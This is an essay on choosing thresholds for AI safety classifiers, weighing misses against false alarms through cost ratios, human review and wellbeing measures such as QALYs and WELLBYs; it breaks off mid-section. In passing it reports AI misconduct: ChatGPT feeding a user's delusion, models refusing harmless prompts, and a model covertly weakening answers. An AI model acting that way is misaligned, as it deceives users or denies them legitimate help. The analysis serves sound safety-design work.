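# Weighing distress, lost trust and rights infringements when setting thresholds for AI safety classifiers

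## What do safety classifiers decide, and whom can their mistakes harm?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a message, a reply or an account for harmfulness, so that a larger system can allow it, block it, reroute it or send it for review. Social media platforms and AI companies run these classifiers because people write far more than any staff could read. The company sets a cut-off score that determines whether anything happens to the person who wrote the message. Almost any cut-off lets some harmful things through and catches some harmless ones, so the company has to judge how bad one mistake is compared with the other. This is hard even when both mistakes only lose money, and harder when they cause fear, lost trust or infringed rights, which have no market price.

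The most familiar safety classifier is the content filter on a platform. Someone posts a comment under a stranger's photograph, the filter scores it for harassment, and the platform leaves it up, removes it or queues it for a moderator. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper by the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes automated classifiers making this choice across social media.

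A refusal classifier scores what a user asks a chatbot, or what the model is about to answer. Suppose a user of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, asks what an odd blood test value means. If the model's biology safeguards flag the question, the system passes it to a less capable model, which is called a "fallback". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these fallbacks by about 85% in testing, and lists lab results and symptoms among the everyday topics where users should now see fewer of them.

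Misuse detectors look at accounts and whole conversations, often over weeks. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag an account or chat, and trained staff then read it in context. The detector itself only selects what staff review. Staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others.

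### Scores, thresholds and the two mistakes

All of these systems work in the same basic way. The classifier gives each item a score, and the system acts when the score reaches a threshold, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. The system can make two kinds of error: acting against something harmless, called a false alarm or false positive, and failing to act against something harmful, called a miss or false negative. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

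That trade holds within one classifier, but a better classifier can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 language models with downloadable weights, measuring how often each refused harmless prompts and how often it produced harmful content in response to toxic ones. These models refuse because of their training rather than a separate classifier, but they can make the same two mistakes. Across the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), which suggests that a chatbot that refuses often is no safer for it.

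Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful. It is usually small, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than there are harmful items. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual rates of harm, so that about 30% of the items scored 0.3 are harmful. Without calibration, an operator who sets the threshold at 0.9 may believe that nine in ten flagged items deserve action when only six in ten do. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports tests of nine models that screen chatbot inputs and outputs, and recommends that developers check calibration whenever they release such a model.

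The meaning of "in fact harmful" depends on the classifier and on the action being considered. For a content filter, it may mean that the post breaks a written rule, which a careful reader can check. For a misuse detector, it may mean that the user is going to hurt somebody, and nobody reading the chat can verify that at the time. A chat that plainly justifies closing an account may also fall well short of justifying a call to the police.

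### Who pays for a miss, and who for a false alarm

When a safety classifier misses something harmful, the miss usually hurts someone other than the company responsible for it. A threat that gets past a filter reaches its target, and a chatbot's user may be harmed when its safeguards fail. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviewed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT, over nearly a month, persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags the messages ChatGPT sent him.

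The most serious documented miss occurred after a misuse detector had worked. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged violent chats from an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, in Canada. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and some urged it, according to 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Managers and lawyers decided against it, partly because they thought the chats were fantasy and partly to protect the user's privacy. The company banned the account, but Van Rootselaar was using another two days later. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old killed eight people and injured 27 in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

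정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* explains OpenAI's position that the chats met its threshold for a ban but not its higher internal threshold for a police report. So the first threshold worked, and the miss happened at the second, which people applied. Nobody has yet shown that a report would have prevented the killings. OpenAI says it would report the same account under its present rules.

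The massacre doesn't by itself show that the bar for telling the police should be low, because in hindsight we see only the account that led to it, and not the similar ones that led to nothing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown. It is unknown how many of those users had been writing fiction or venting. Looking at the same facts under Korean law, 정 points out that a company that keeps quiet risks being accused of negligence, while one that hands over chats without an urgent threat to life may breach data protection law.

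False alarms harm people who have done nothing wrong, and the harm depends on what the system does after flagging them. When a content filter makes this mistake, it silences lawful speech. In January 2025, Meta admitted that automated flagging had caused many moderation errors. EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the admission and noted reports that some of the errors had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. Readers also miss what a filter wrongly blocks, and they rarely know it.

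When a refusal classifier makes a mistake, the user with the blood test gets a weaker answer or none. Some refusals in Al Hasan and Biswas's data are also insulting. When a user expressed pride in being Jewish, Llama-3-8B responded by refusing to say anything discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused about 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. It also produced harmful content about Jewish people more often than about Muslims, though both rates were under 0.2%. A group can therefore fare badly on both kinds of mistake, and a single error rate for the whole population will not show this.

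A false alarm from a misuse detector exposes a private conversation to a stranger. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a former reviewer, Sarah, who felt that she "read people's diaries for a living". OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. These protections reduce the exposure but don't remove it, because the reviewer has to read the chat to find out that the alarm was false. The company has also let privacy outweigh safety at a later stage. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police because people's exchanges with ChatGPT are so private.

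### Distress, trust erosion and rights infringement

These injuries differ in kind, and much confusion about thresholds comes from treating them as one thing called "harm".

Distress exists only when somebody experiences it, and it varies in intensity and duration. A minute's alarm at a rude message and a month of dread after a threat differ in both, and one could at least try to measure those differences.

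Trust erosion is a change in what people expect of a system or institution. A patient who once expected a chatbot to give straight answers to her health questions, and no longer does, has lost trust even if she isn't upset. The loss shows up in her later behavior, for instance when she stops asking.

A rights infringement is a wrong done to somebody, whether or not that person feels harmed. Whether one has occurred depends on what one party did to another and with what justification. The victim's feelings may be evidence of an infringement, but they do not determine whether one occurred.

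Reading someone's messages covertly may infringe their rights without causing distress or lost trust. For example, a woman writes to a chatbot about her marriage, and a misuse detector flags the chat by mistake. A reviewer reads all of it, sees nothing wrong and closes the file. The woman never finds out, so she feels no distress and trusts the company as much as she did before. If she had a right that strangers should not read those messages, the reviewer still infringed it.

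Now suppose she learns of it a year later. Her distress and loss of trust begin that day, a year after the infringement. Or suppose nobody read anything, but a false rumour spreads that staff read every chat. Thousands of people may be upset and trust the company less, although no reviewer has infringed anyone's right to privacy.

People could disagree about whether the reviewer wronged her. OpenAI tells the public that trained staff assess flagged conversations, and a defender of the practice would say that a user with fair notice has no complaint when the purpose is to prevent violence. A critic would answer that few users read such notices, and that in a false alarm there was no violence to prevent. This disagreement affects only whether her rights were infringed, since she suffered no distress or loss of trust in either case.

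A more radical view is that only experiences matter, so violating a right does no harm beyond its effect on people's feelings. On that view, the only harm in secret reading is the risk that it will be discovered. This implies that a company can make its false alarms less harmful by hiding them better, which is hard to accept. Any method that relies on complaints or reported feelings will also miss undiscovered reading, whatever its designers believe about rights.

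Something close to the covert case arose with Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, besides restrictions that visibly redirected users, the model had one that weakened its answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users who didn't notice that an answer had been weakened had no reason to be distressed. Critics objected because they expected a tool to do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't. Once Anthropic had disclosed the practice, any user could wonder whether a disappointing answer had been weakened, so the loss of trust could spread far beyond the few requests affected. The parallel is loose because nobody's messages were at stake, and the wrong, if there was one, was closer to deception than to intrusion.

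### The cost judgement inside accuracy and F1

Developers tend to sum up a classifier in one figure, and the common figures already imply how much weight a miss gets relative to a false alarm. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three research conferences held in 2024. Accuracy, the share of items a classifier gets right, was the most common measure at two of them, one on machine learning and one on fairness and accountability. They also show that choosing the most accurate classifier amounts to minimising total harm on the assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, they note, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

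Take a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and four imaginary classifiers:

| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 1,000 | 0 | 99.90% | 0 |
| Reluctant | 400 | 100 | 99.95% | 0.71 |
| Eager | 100 | 400 | 99.95% | 0.78 |
| Very eager | 10 | 2,000 | 99.80% | 0.50 |

The reluctant and eager classifiers are equally accurate, and the very eager one, which catches 990 of the 1,000 harmful messages, is less accurate than flagging nothing. Ranking them by accuracy is absurd if the messages are death threats and the action is a short delay for review, but it looks fairly sensible if the messages are mild insults and the action is a permanent ban.

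F1 is the usual measure when harmful items are rare. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, in an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) point out in *F* that it ignores the harmless items that the classifier correctly leaves alone. That may be acceptable in document search, where nobody cares about the irrelevant pages that weren't returned, but it is less suitable for private conversation, where being left alone is a large part of what users want.

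Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 also implies a cost ratio, k, which is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for a calibrated classifier the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can reach. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 should therefore act at 0.4, the threshold an operator would choose if they thought a miss was one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. If the best F1 is only 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.2 and the implied ratio rises to four. The ratio rises because the classifier is worse, even though the harm to victims is the same. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5, so an operator who maximises F1 can never treat a false alarm as worse than a miss, even when the action is to send police to a person's door. In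 the extreme case, a classifier that gives every item the same score gets its best F1 by flagging everything.

Al Hasan and Biswas report the two error rates side by side and leave the reader to weigh them. On one set of test prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless ones and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones. Airavata did worse on both measures, at 40.70% and 11.70%, so Qwen is preferable however the two errors are weighted. Falcon-3-7B refused 9.47% of the harmless prompts but gave no harmful answers. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful and these rates hold in use, choosing Falcon over Qwen means refusing roughly 5,400 more harmless prompts for each harmful answer prevented, which makes sense only if k is at least 5,400. The harmless prompts in this test were designed to look dangerous, so the figure would be lower for ordinary traffic, but it would be higher if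 harmful prompts were rarer.

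## How does the cost of each mistake fix the threshold?

A short calculation turns the cost ratio k into a threshold. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a conversation the score p, so the chance that it is harmful is p. If the system acts, it makes a mistake only when the conversation is harmless, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If the system does nothing, it makes a mistake only when the conversation is harmful, so the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when

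p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

which rearranges to

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + k).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, k is 99 and the threshold is 0.01, so the system should act even on a conversation that is 98% likely to be harmless. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, as it might be if the action is a police visit, k is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.8. Elkan (2001) derived this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, using the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

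### When correct decisions also have consequences

The simple rule assumes that a correct decision leaves no harm, which is rarely true of distress. A person in crisis may feel only a little better after the classifier correctly identifies them and they see a helpline number. *The threshold model revisited*, a paper on medical decisions, gives separate values to treating and not treating a patient who has the disease, and to treating and not treating one who doesn't. The threshold is then H/(H + B), where H is the harm that acting does to someone who didn't need it, compared with leaving them alone, and B is the benefit that acting brings to someone who did need it, compared with doing nothing. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) takes this form from *The threshold approach to clinical decision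 making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980).

So k is B/H, and the "cost of a miss" should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and an undetected crisis does 20, but a person whom the system reaches in time still suffers 8. Then B is 12, and the threshold is 1/13, or about 0.077, instead of 1/21, or about 0.048. The same correction applies to the decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account. An operator setting a threshold for such reports should count only the deaths that a report would probably prevent, which are fewer than the total. If acting does no good, B is zero and the system should never act, however high the score.

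Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different starting points. Suppose timely help is worth 12 to a distressed person. An operator can record this as a gain of 12 when the system acts or as a loss of 12 when it fails to act. Recording both doubles B, and therefore k, without any new information about distress.

The harm done by refusing is the easiest consequence to forget when setting a refusal classifier's threshold. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a correct answer as +1, a wrong answer as −L and a needless refusal as −R. A model should then answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − R)/(1 + L). If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and zero for refusing, that chance must be at least 91%. If the penalty for refusing is 2, because the user must look for help elsewhere, 73% is enough.

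Weighting errors by their consequences can change which model ranks higher. Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer, and gave each question its own error penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, while the older GPT-5 answered only 61%. But GPT-5 declined 80% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored slightly higher once the penalties were included. Language models set the penalties by judging which errors would have the worst consequences, and human ratings were used to check a sample, so the ranking's reliability depends on those judgements.

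### A common scale, but not money

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so multiplying every cost by the same number does not change it. Costs can therefore be measured in any unit. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. An operator could also use minutes of acute fear, provided that both mistakes can be measured that way.

This requirement is weaker than having a price, but it is still demanding. Knowing only that a miss is worse than a false alarm shows that the threshold should be below 0.5, but not how far below. The operator also needs a common scale before comparing the two mistakes, because a single false alarm from a misuse detector can infringe a right, cause distress and erode trust, and the operator has to add these together to get one number. Someone who thinks that a right has no place on such a scale will reject this step, and may prefer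 a fixed limit on how often the system can infringe it.

### A million conversations a day

A hypothetical chatbot service screens 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 2,000 involve acute distress. When its classifier flags a conversation, the service interrupts with a message about crisis support. The classifier has three possible settings. Setting A catches 90% of the distressed conversations and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. Setting B catches 70% with 1% false alarms, and setting C catches 50% with 0.1%. The totals below count each false alarm as 1 and each miss as k.

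| Setting | Caught | Misses | False alarms | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 | 200 | 49,900 | 49,900 + 200k |
| B | 1,400 | 600 | 9,980 | 9,980 + 600k |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 998 | 998 + 1,000k |

Moving from C to B catches 400 more distressed conversations and adds 8,982 false alarms, or about 22 for each extra catch. Moving from B to A catches another 400 but adds 39,920 false alarms, or about 100 for each. So C is the best of the three when k is below about 22, B between about 22 and 100, and A above about 100. Switching the classifier off beats C if k is below about 1, and interrupting everybody beats A if k is above about 4,700.

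These boundaries follow from the threshold formula. B flags 9,382 conversations that C doesn't, and 400 of them, or 4.3%, involve distress. The formula gives a threshold of 4.3% when k is about 22, so the company should include that group only if it would act on a conversation with a 4.3% chance of distress.

A method for valuing distress therefore doesn't have to produce an exact figure. Estimates of 30 and 80 for k differ by a factor of almost three, but both lead to B. A range of 15 to 150, however, is too wide to rule out any of the three settings. When k is near the boundary between two settings, choosing the wrong one of the two also adds little to the total cost. If the true k is 25, choosing C instead of B raises that cost by only 4%, whereas choosing A more than doubles it.

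The boundaries depend on prevalence because the company is comparing error rates, which don't reflect how common distress is. The basic formula leaves prevalence out because a calibrated score already reflects it. If only 1,000 conversations a day involved distress and the error rates stayed the same, the boundaries would double to about 45 and 200. Liu and colleagues give the general relation: at the best setting, the gain in the catch rate per unit of extra false-alarm rate equals H/B divided by the odds that an item is harmful. A company that copies its settings from a service with more distressed users will therefore interrupt too many people, even if the two companies agree on k.

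The classifier scored the 400 conversations at stake between C and B lower than the 1,000 it catches at every setting. If milder distress is harder to detect, missing one of these 400 is less bad than missing an average case, and the company should use the lower figure when it compares C with B. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes this situation, in which probabilities and values vary together, from the simpler one in which they are independent.

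### Adding human review

Many services have a third option, which is to ask a person. Pauker and Kassirer analyzed the same kind of choice for a doctor who can order a test before deciding on treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment when the disease is unlikely enough, treat at once when it is likely enough, and order the test only when the likelihood falls in between.

Suppose wrongly blocking a message has a cost of 1, allowing a harmful one has a cost of 20, and review by a person who never makes mistakes has a cost of 0.3. For a message with probability p of harm, the expected cost is 20p if the system allows it, 1 − p if it blocks it, and 0.3 if it sends it to review. Allowing has the lowest expected cost when p is below 0.015 (20p < 0.3), and blocking does when p is above 0.7 (1 − p < 0.3). The system should send everything in between to a reviewer. Without reviewers, it would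 block everything above 0.048.

With this option, each valuation affects only one threshold. The lower threshold is the cost of review divided by the cost of a miss, and the upper one depends only on the cost of review and the cost of a false alarm. If the company decides that distress is ten times worse than it thought, the lower threshold falls to 0.0015 and the upper one stays at 0.7. The system will send far more messages to human reviewers, but it won't block any more of them automatically.

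The review cost of 0.3 has to include any intrusion on privacy as well as the reviewer's wages. Reading a public post intrudes on nobody, but reading a private chat is part of the harm, as it was for the woman who wrote to a chatbot about her marriage. With the other costs as above, an operator who sets the cost of a review above about 0.95 should never use one, because allowing or blocking then has a lower expected cost at every score.

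Real reviewers also make mistakes. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives a calculation for imperfect medical tests that applies directly here. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful messages and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones, the range for review shrinks from 0.015–0.7 to roughly 0.019–0.22. The upper threshold falls so far because, when messages are probably harmful, letting through one in ten of the harmful ones does a lot of damage. But this calculation may undervalue review. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors test too little if they treat a graded result as a plain yes or no. A reviewer can likewise require stronger evidence before blocking a message that the classifier scored low, which makes review more useful than fixed error rates suggest.

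Platforms already use this arrangement, though they don't necessarily derive it from costs. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that automatically removes reported content above one threshold and leaves the rest to moderators. For new content, a model skips the clearly harmless items and moderators review the rest. The paper's method picks thresholds that automate as many decisions as possible while keeping precision at a target level, such as that of human moderators. It doesn't account for how bad a miss is, so the cost ratio stays implicit.

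The range of scores worth reviewing also depends on how full the review queue is. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes moderation queues that rank posts by expected views, predicted severity and review time. When the queue is full, reading one post delays another that may be worse. That delay adds to the burden of each review, so the range narrows.

The range can also select the wrong items for review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports that a model may give high-confidence scores to exactly the posts that people disagree about, such as satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. If a reclaimed slur gets a score of 0.95, the rule above blocks it without review, which would be correct if the score were a true probability.

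### Weighting the training instead of moving the threshold

Developers can also account for the cost of each mistake earlier, while training the classifier. Training normally minimises a loss function that penalises each score for its distance from the right answer. If the developer multiplies the penalty for harmful examples by a weight w, the classifier learns to overstate the chance of harm. For example, if five of 100 similar conversations are harmful and the weight is 20, those five count as 100 against the 95 harmless ones, so the classifier learns a score of 100/195, or 0.51, when the true chance is 0.05. In general, the weighting turns a true probability p into a score of wp/(wp + 1 − p).

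Training with a weight of 20 and using a threshold of 0.5 leads to the same decisions as training without a weight and using a threshold of 1/21, because the weighted score passes 0.5 exactly when the true probability passes 1/21. Either method correctly applies a k of 20, but using both applies it twice. A weighted score of 1/21 corresponds to a true probability of 1/401, which is the right threshold for a k of 400. In the million-conversation example, a company that believes k is 20 should choose setting C, which produces 998 false alarms a day. If one team weights the training and another lowers the threshold without knowing this, the combined effect is the same as using a k of 400, for which the best setting is A, with 49,900 false alarms a day.

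Elkan recommends training the classifier on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. The scores then remain estimates of probability, and the company can revise k without retraining. It can also use the same score for several actions, with a low threshold for showing a helpline and a high one for calling the police. If the classifier ranks items well but its probabilities are inaccurate, Elkan suggests finding the best threshold by testing different ones on real cases.

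Weighting may still help when the classifier is small and fast. Parra and co-authors showed that, given enough data, moving the threshold is the best method when the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. If a small classifier isn't that flexible, it will be inaccurate in some cases, and weighting can shift the inaccuracy towards cases where it does less damage. A developer who uses weighting has to convert the scores back, or choose the threshold by testing, before applying k.

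### Can an operator simply tell a language model the costs?

Some safety classifiers are now language models that read a written policy and return a verdict, so developers may want to state in the prompt how harmful each kind of mistake is. The threshold rule would then work only if the model based its probability estimate on the evidence alone and used the harms only to choose its verdict.

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this on four models that review computer code, using 720 proposed software changes, half of which had failed automated tests. Each model judged the same change with the same evidence under two prompts. One prompt treated both mistakes as equally bad. The other treated accepting a faulty change as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and stated the resulting threshold. The models' estimates of the chance of failure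 differed between prompts by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. After the researchers subtracted ordinary variation between repeated answers, a clear effect of 4 to 7 points remained in three of the four models. In one test, Mistral-medium-3.5 gave the threshold printed in the prompt as its own estimate in 37 of 80 cases.

The models' decisions also got worse. Under the 10:1 costs, their decisions had a cost of between 1.4 and 3.7 units per software issue, compared with 1 unit for rejecting every change. When the researchers used ordinary code to apply the 10:1 rule to the probabilities the models had given under equal costs, the cost fell to between 1.0 and 1.13 units.

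In an earlier experiment, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let models answer or skip exam questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. But the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Applying the rule outside the model helped here too. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, it raised GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero.

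The two studies may disagree less than they seem to about whether costs affect a model's probabilities, because individual estimates can move a long way in both directions without changing the average. Grok-4.3's estimates moved by an average of 13.6 points in Kudum and colleagues' main comparison, but its mean estimate rose by only 0.1 in a separate controlled comparison.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models were "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated the penalty. Building the penalty into the rewards during training did produce models with different levels of caution, but models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to any. Training for a fixed penalty has the same drawback as weighted training, because a company that changes k needs a new model.

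Even when a model responds to costs, its response can depend on how they are worded. Liu and colleagues gave four models with downloadable weights the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. They tried 11 cost ratios and three ways of phrasing them. A model passed if raising the cost of a miss pushed it towards "high" and raising the cost of a false alarm pushed it towards "low". Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed. The two larger models passed with the original wording but failed with the other two phrasings. Every model's internal activity contained information about which mistake was worse, so the models failed because they didn't use that information properly.

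The closest evidence on safety classifiers themselves concerns thresholds that operators set in words, such as "any violation" or "clear and significant violations". Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked four small models to judge whether AI agents had behaved safely. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction, so the models were responding to the policy. But rewording a policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no change beyond that variation. An operator who tidies up a policy's wording may therefore unknowingly move a smaller model's threshold.

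Newer and larger models are better at this. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that GPT-5.4 closely followed stated cost ratios in emergency triage, while Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than the stated ratios required. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that models' medical decisions reflected information about the patient that was missing from their stated probabilities, although this gap was small for the strongest models.

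Cheap models are the natural choice for screening a million conversations a day, but they need more help turning probabilities and costs into decisions. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on 200 cases from 20 datasets, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing each decision. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Further training on the correct procedure greatly reduced this. When they wrote out their reasoning, three of the trained models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases described in a familiar style, though they did worse on styles they hadn't seen. The study also replaced one or both costs in some prompts with irrelevant text. Before the extra training, models answering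 without reasoning correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which one, in only 11% to 43% of cases. A small model that is given no cost ratio will usually make a decision anyway, and so apply a ratio that nobody chose.

It is safer to ask the model only for a probability and apply k in code, where anyone in the company can see the number and dispute it. But this design can't make up for a weak classifier. When Kudum and colleagues built such a system and set the cost ratio at 10:1, it rejected every proposed change because none had a low enough estimated chance of failure. Similarly, a company that puts a very high value on preventing distress, but has a classifier that can't tell distressed users from the rest, will interrupt everybody.

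## Can distress be measured in units of health or wellbeing?

To put a figure on k, an operator needs to measure a missed crisis and an unwanted interruption on the same scale. Health economists have a scale for suffering because health services must choose between treatments that relieve different kinds of it. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year in full health or a longer time at lower quality. Full health has a quality weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0. If anxiety lowers somebody's quality weight from 0.9 to 0.7 for three months, they lose 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 QALYs.

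### Where the weights come from

Researchers find the weights by asking people what they would give up to escape a condition. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living with severe anxiety for the rest of their life and taking a treatment that would cure them with probability p and otherwise kill them at once. The researcher varies p until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 0.85, severe anxiety has a weight of 0.85. A time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. Someone who thinks ten years with severe anxiety is as good as eight years in full health gives severe anxiety a weight of 0.8. The two methods can give different weights, partly because a person who hates gambling with their life will accept only a tiny risk of death, which makes the anxiety look milder.

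Researchers rarely ask patients to make such choices. Instead, patients usually fill in a questionnaire such as EQ-5D, rating their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The researchers then look up the weight for that combination of answers. The weights come from a separate survey in which members of the public made trade-offs like those above. Distress therefore affects the weight through one of the five items.

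The disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease study run the other way, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Interviewers describe two people in a few lines each and ask which of them is healthier. Across thousands of answers, the share of respondents who pick each person shows how far apart the two conditions are. If 95% pick the same person, the conditions must be far apart, and if respondents split evenly, they must be close. A statistical model uses these splits to place every condition on one scale, and further questions comparing deaths prevented with illnesses prevented anchor the scale at 0 and 1. Paired comparisons are much easier to answer than gambles. But asking who is healthier can miss distress, because someone who has just received a death threat may be terrified and still perfectly healthy.

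A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Researchers estimate how reported life satisfaction differs between people who have had an experience and people who haven't, rather than asking people to imagine an illness. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lists such estimates. Unemployment, for example, is associated with a loss of 0.46 points on top of the effect of the lost income. Life satisfaction also reflects loneliness, work and relationships, which EQ-5D leaves out. It reflects health too, so an analyst who adds QALYs and WELLBYs for the same injury may count it twice.

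### What a WELLBY is worth

HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one starts from the government's value for a QALY, £70,158 in the same prices. People with no health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and the guidance assumes a life at 1 is as bad as being dead. One QALY then equals seven WELLBYs, so each WELLBY is worth about £10,000. The higher estimate, about £16,000, is the extra income that would make up for a lost point of life satisfaction, calculated from the relationship between income and satisfaction.

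The assumption about death is shaky, since a small British study put the point where life is as bad as death nearer 2, which would raise the lower estimate to about £11,700. The averaging also changes the exchange rate between the units. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a QALY equals only 5.4 WELLBYs, not seven. An operator who measured missed crises in QALYs and false alarms in WELLBYs could change k by 30% just by switching between these two rates.

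Bahl (2025), in *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?*, gives a later figure of £15,920, but this is the Treasury's value updated to 2024 prices, not a new estimate. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's main manual on appraising public spending, refers readers to the separate wellbeing guidance for the latest value. When a member of parliament asked the Chancellor in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance, she pointed to the 2021 text and announced no new number, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

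If the harms from both mistakes are measured in WELLBYs, the price of a WELLBY cancels out of k. The price matters only when the operator compares distress with a monetary cost, such as a moderator's wages.

Changing the method can do more damage, because it can alter the ratio between two harms. The Treasury guidance includes a study of flooding among a water company's customers. Sewage inside the house was about nine times as bad as sewage outside it when valued by the effect on life satisfaction, and 14 times as bad when valued by a survey about paying to reduce the risk.

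### From wellbeing to a cost ratio

The chatbot service that screens a million conversations a day interrupts some users with a message about crisis support. Suppose, for illustration, that a timely message prevents a distressed person from losing one point of life satisfaction for a week, and that a needless one lowers a user's life satisfaction by a tenth of a point for a day. At £13,000 a WELLBY, a miss costs about £250 (£13,000/52) and a false alarm about £3.56 (£1,300/365). So k is about 70, and the service should choose setting B, which is best when k is between about 22 and 100.

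This conclusion is fragile. If the message spares the person two weeks of distress instead of one, k doubles to 140 and setting A is best, which raises the number of false alarms from 9,980 to 49,900 a day. If the message relieves only a quarter of a week's distress, k drops to about 18 and setting C is best. A one-point loss is also large, more than twice the loss associated with unemployment, though here it lasts only a week.

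The calculation is more useful in reverse. HM Treasury recommends looking for a "switching value", the value at which the preferred option stops being worthwhile. If a false alarm still lowers wellbeing by a tenth of a point for a day, the service should choose B as long as a timely message spares a distressed person the equivalent of between about two and ten days at one point lower. People who treat distressed patients could sensibly debate that range, whereas they would struggle to give a value for k.

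### A suicide-risk threshold built on QALYs

The closest existing case of a classifier threshold derived from QALYs comes from medicine. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) calculates how accurate a predictor of suicide attempts must be before American doctors should act on it.

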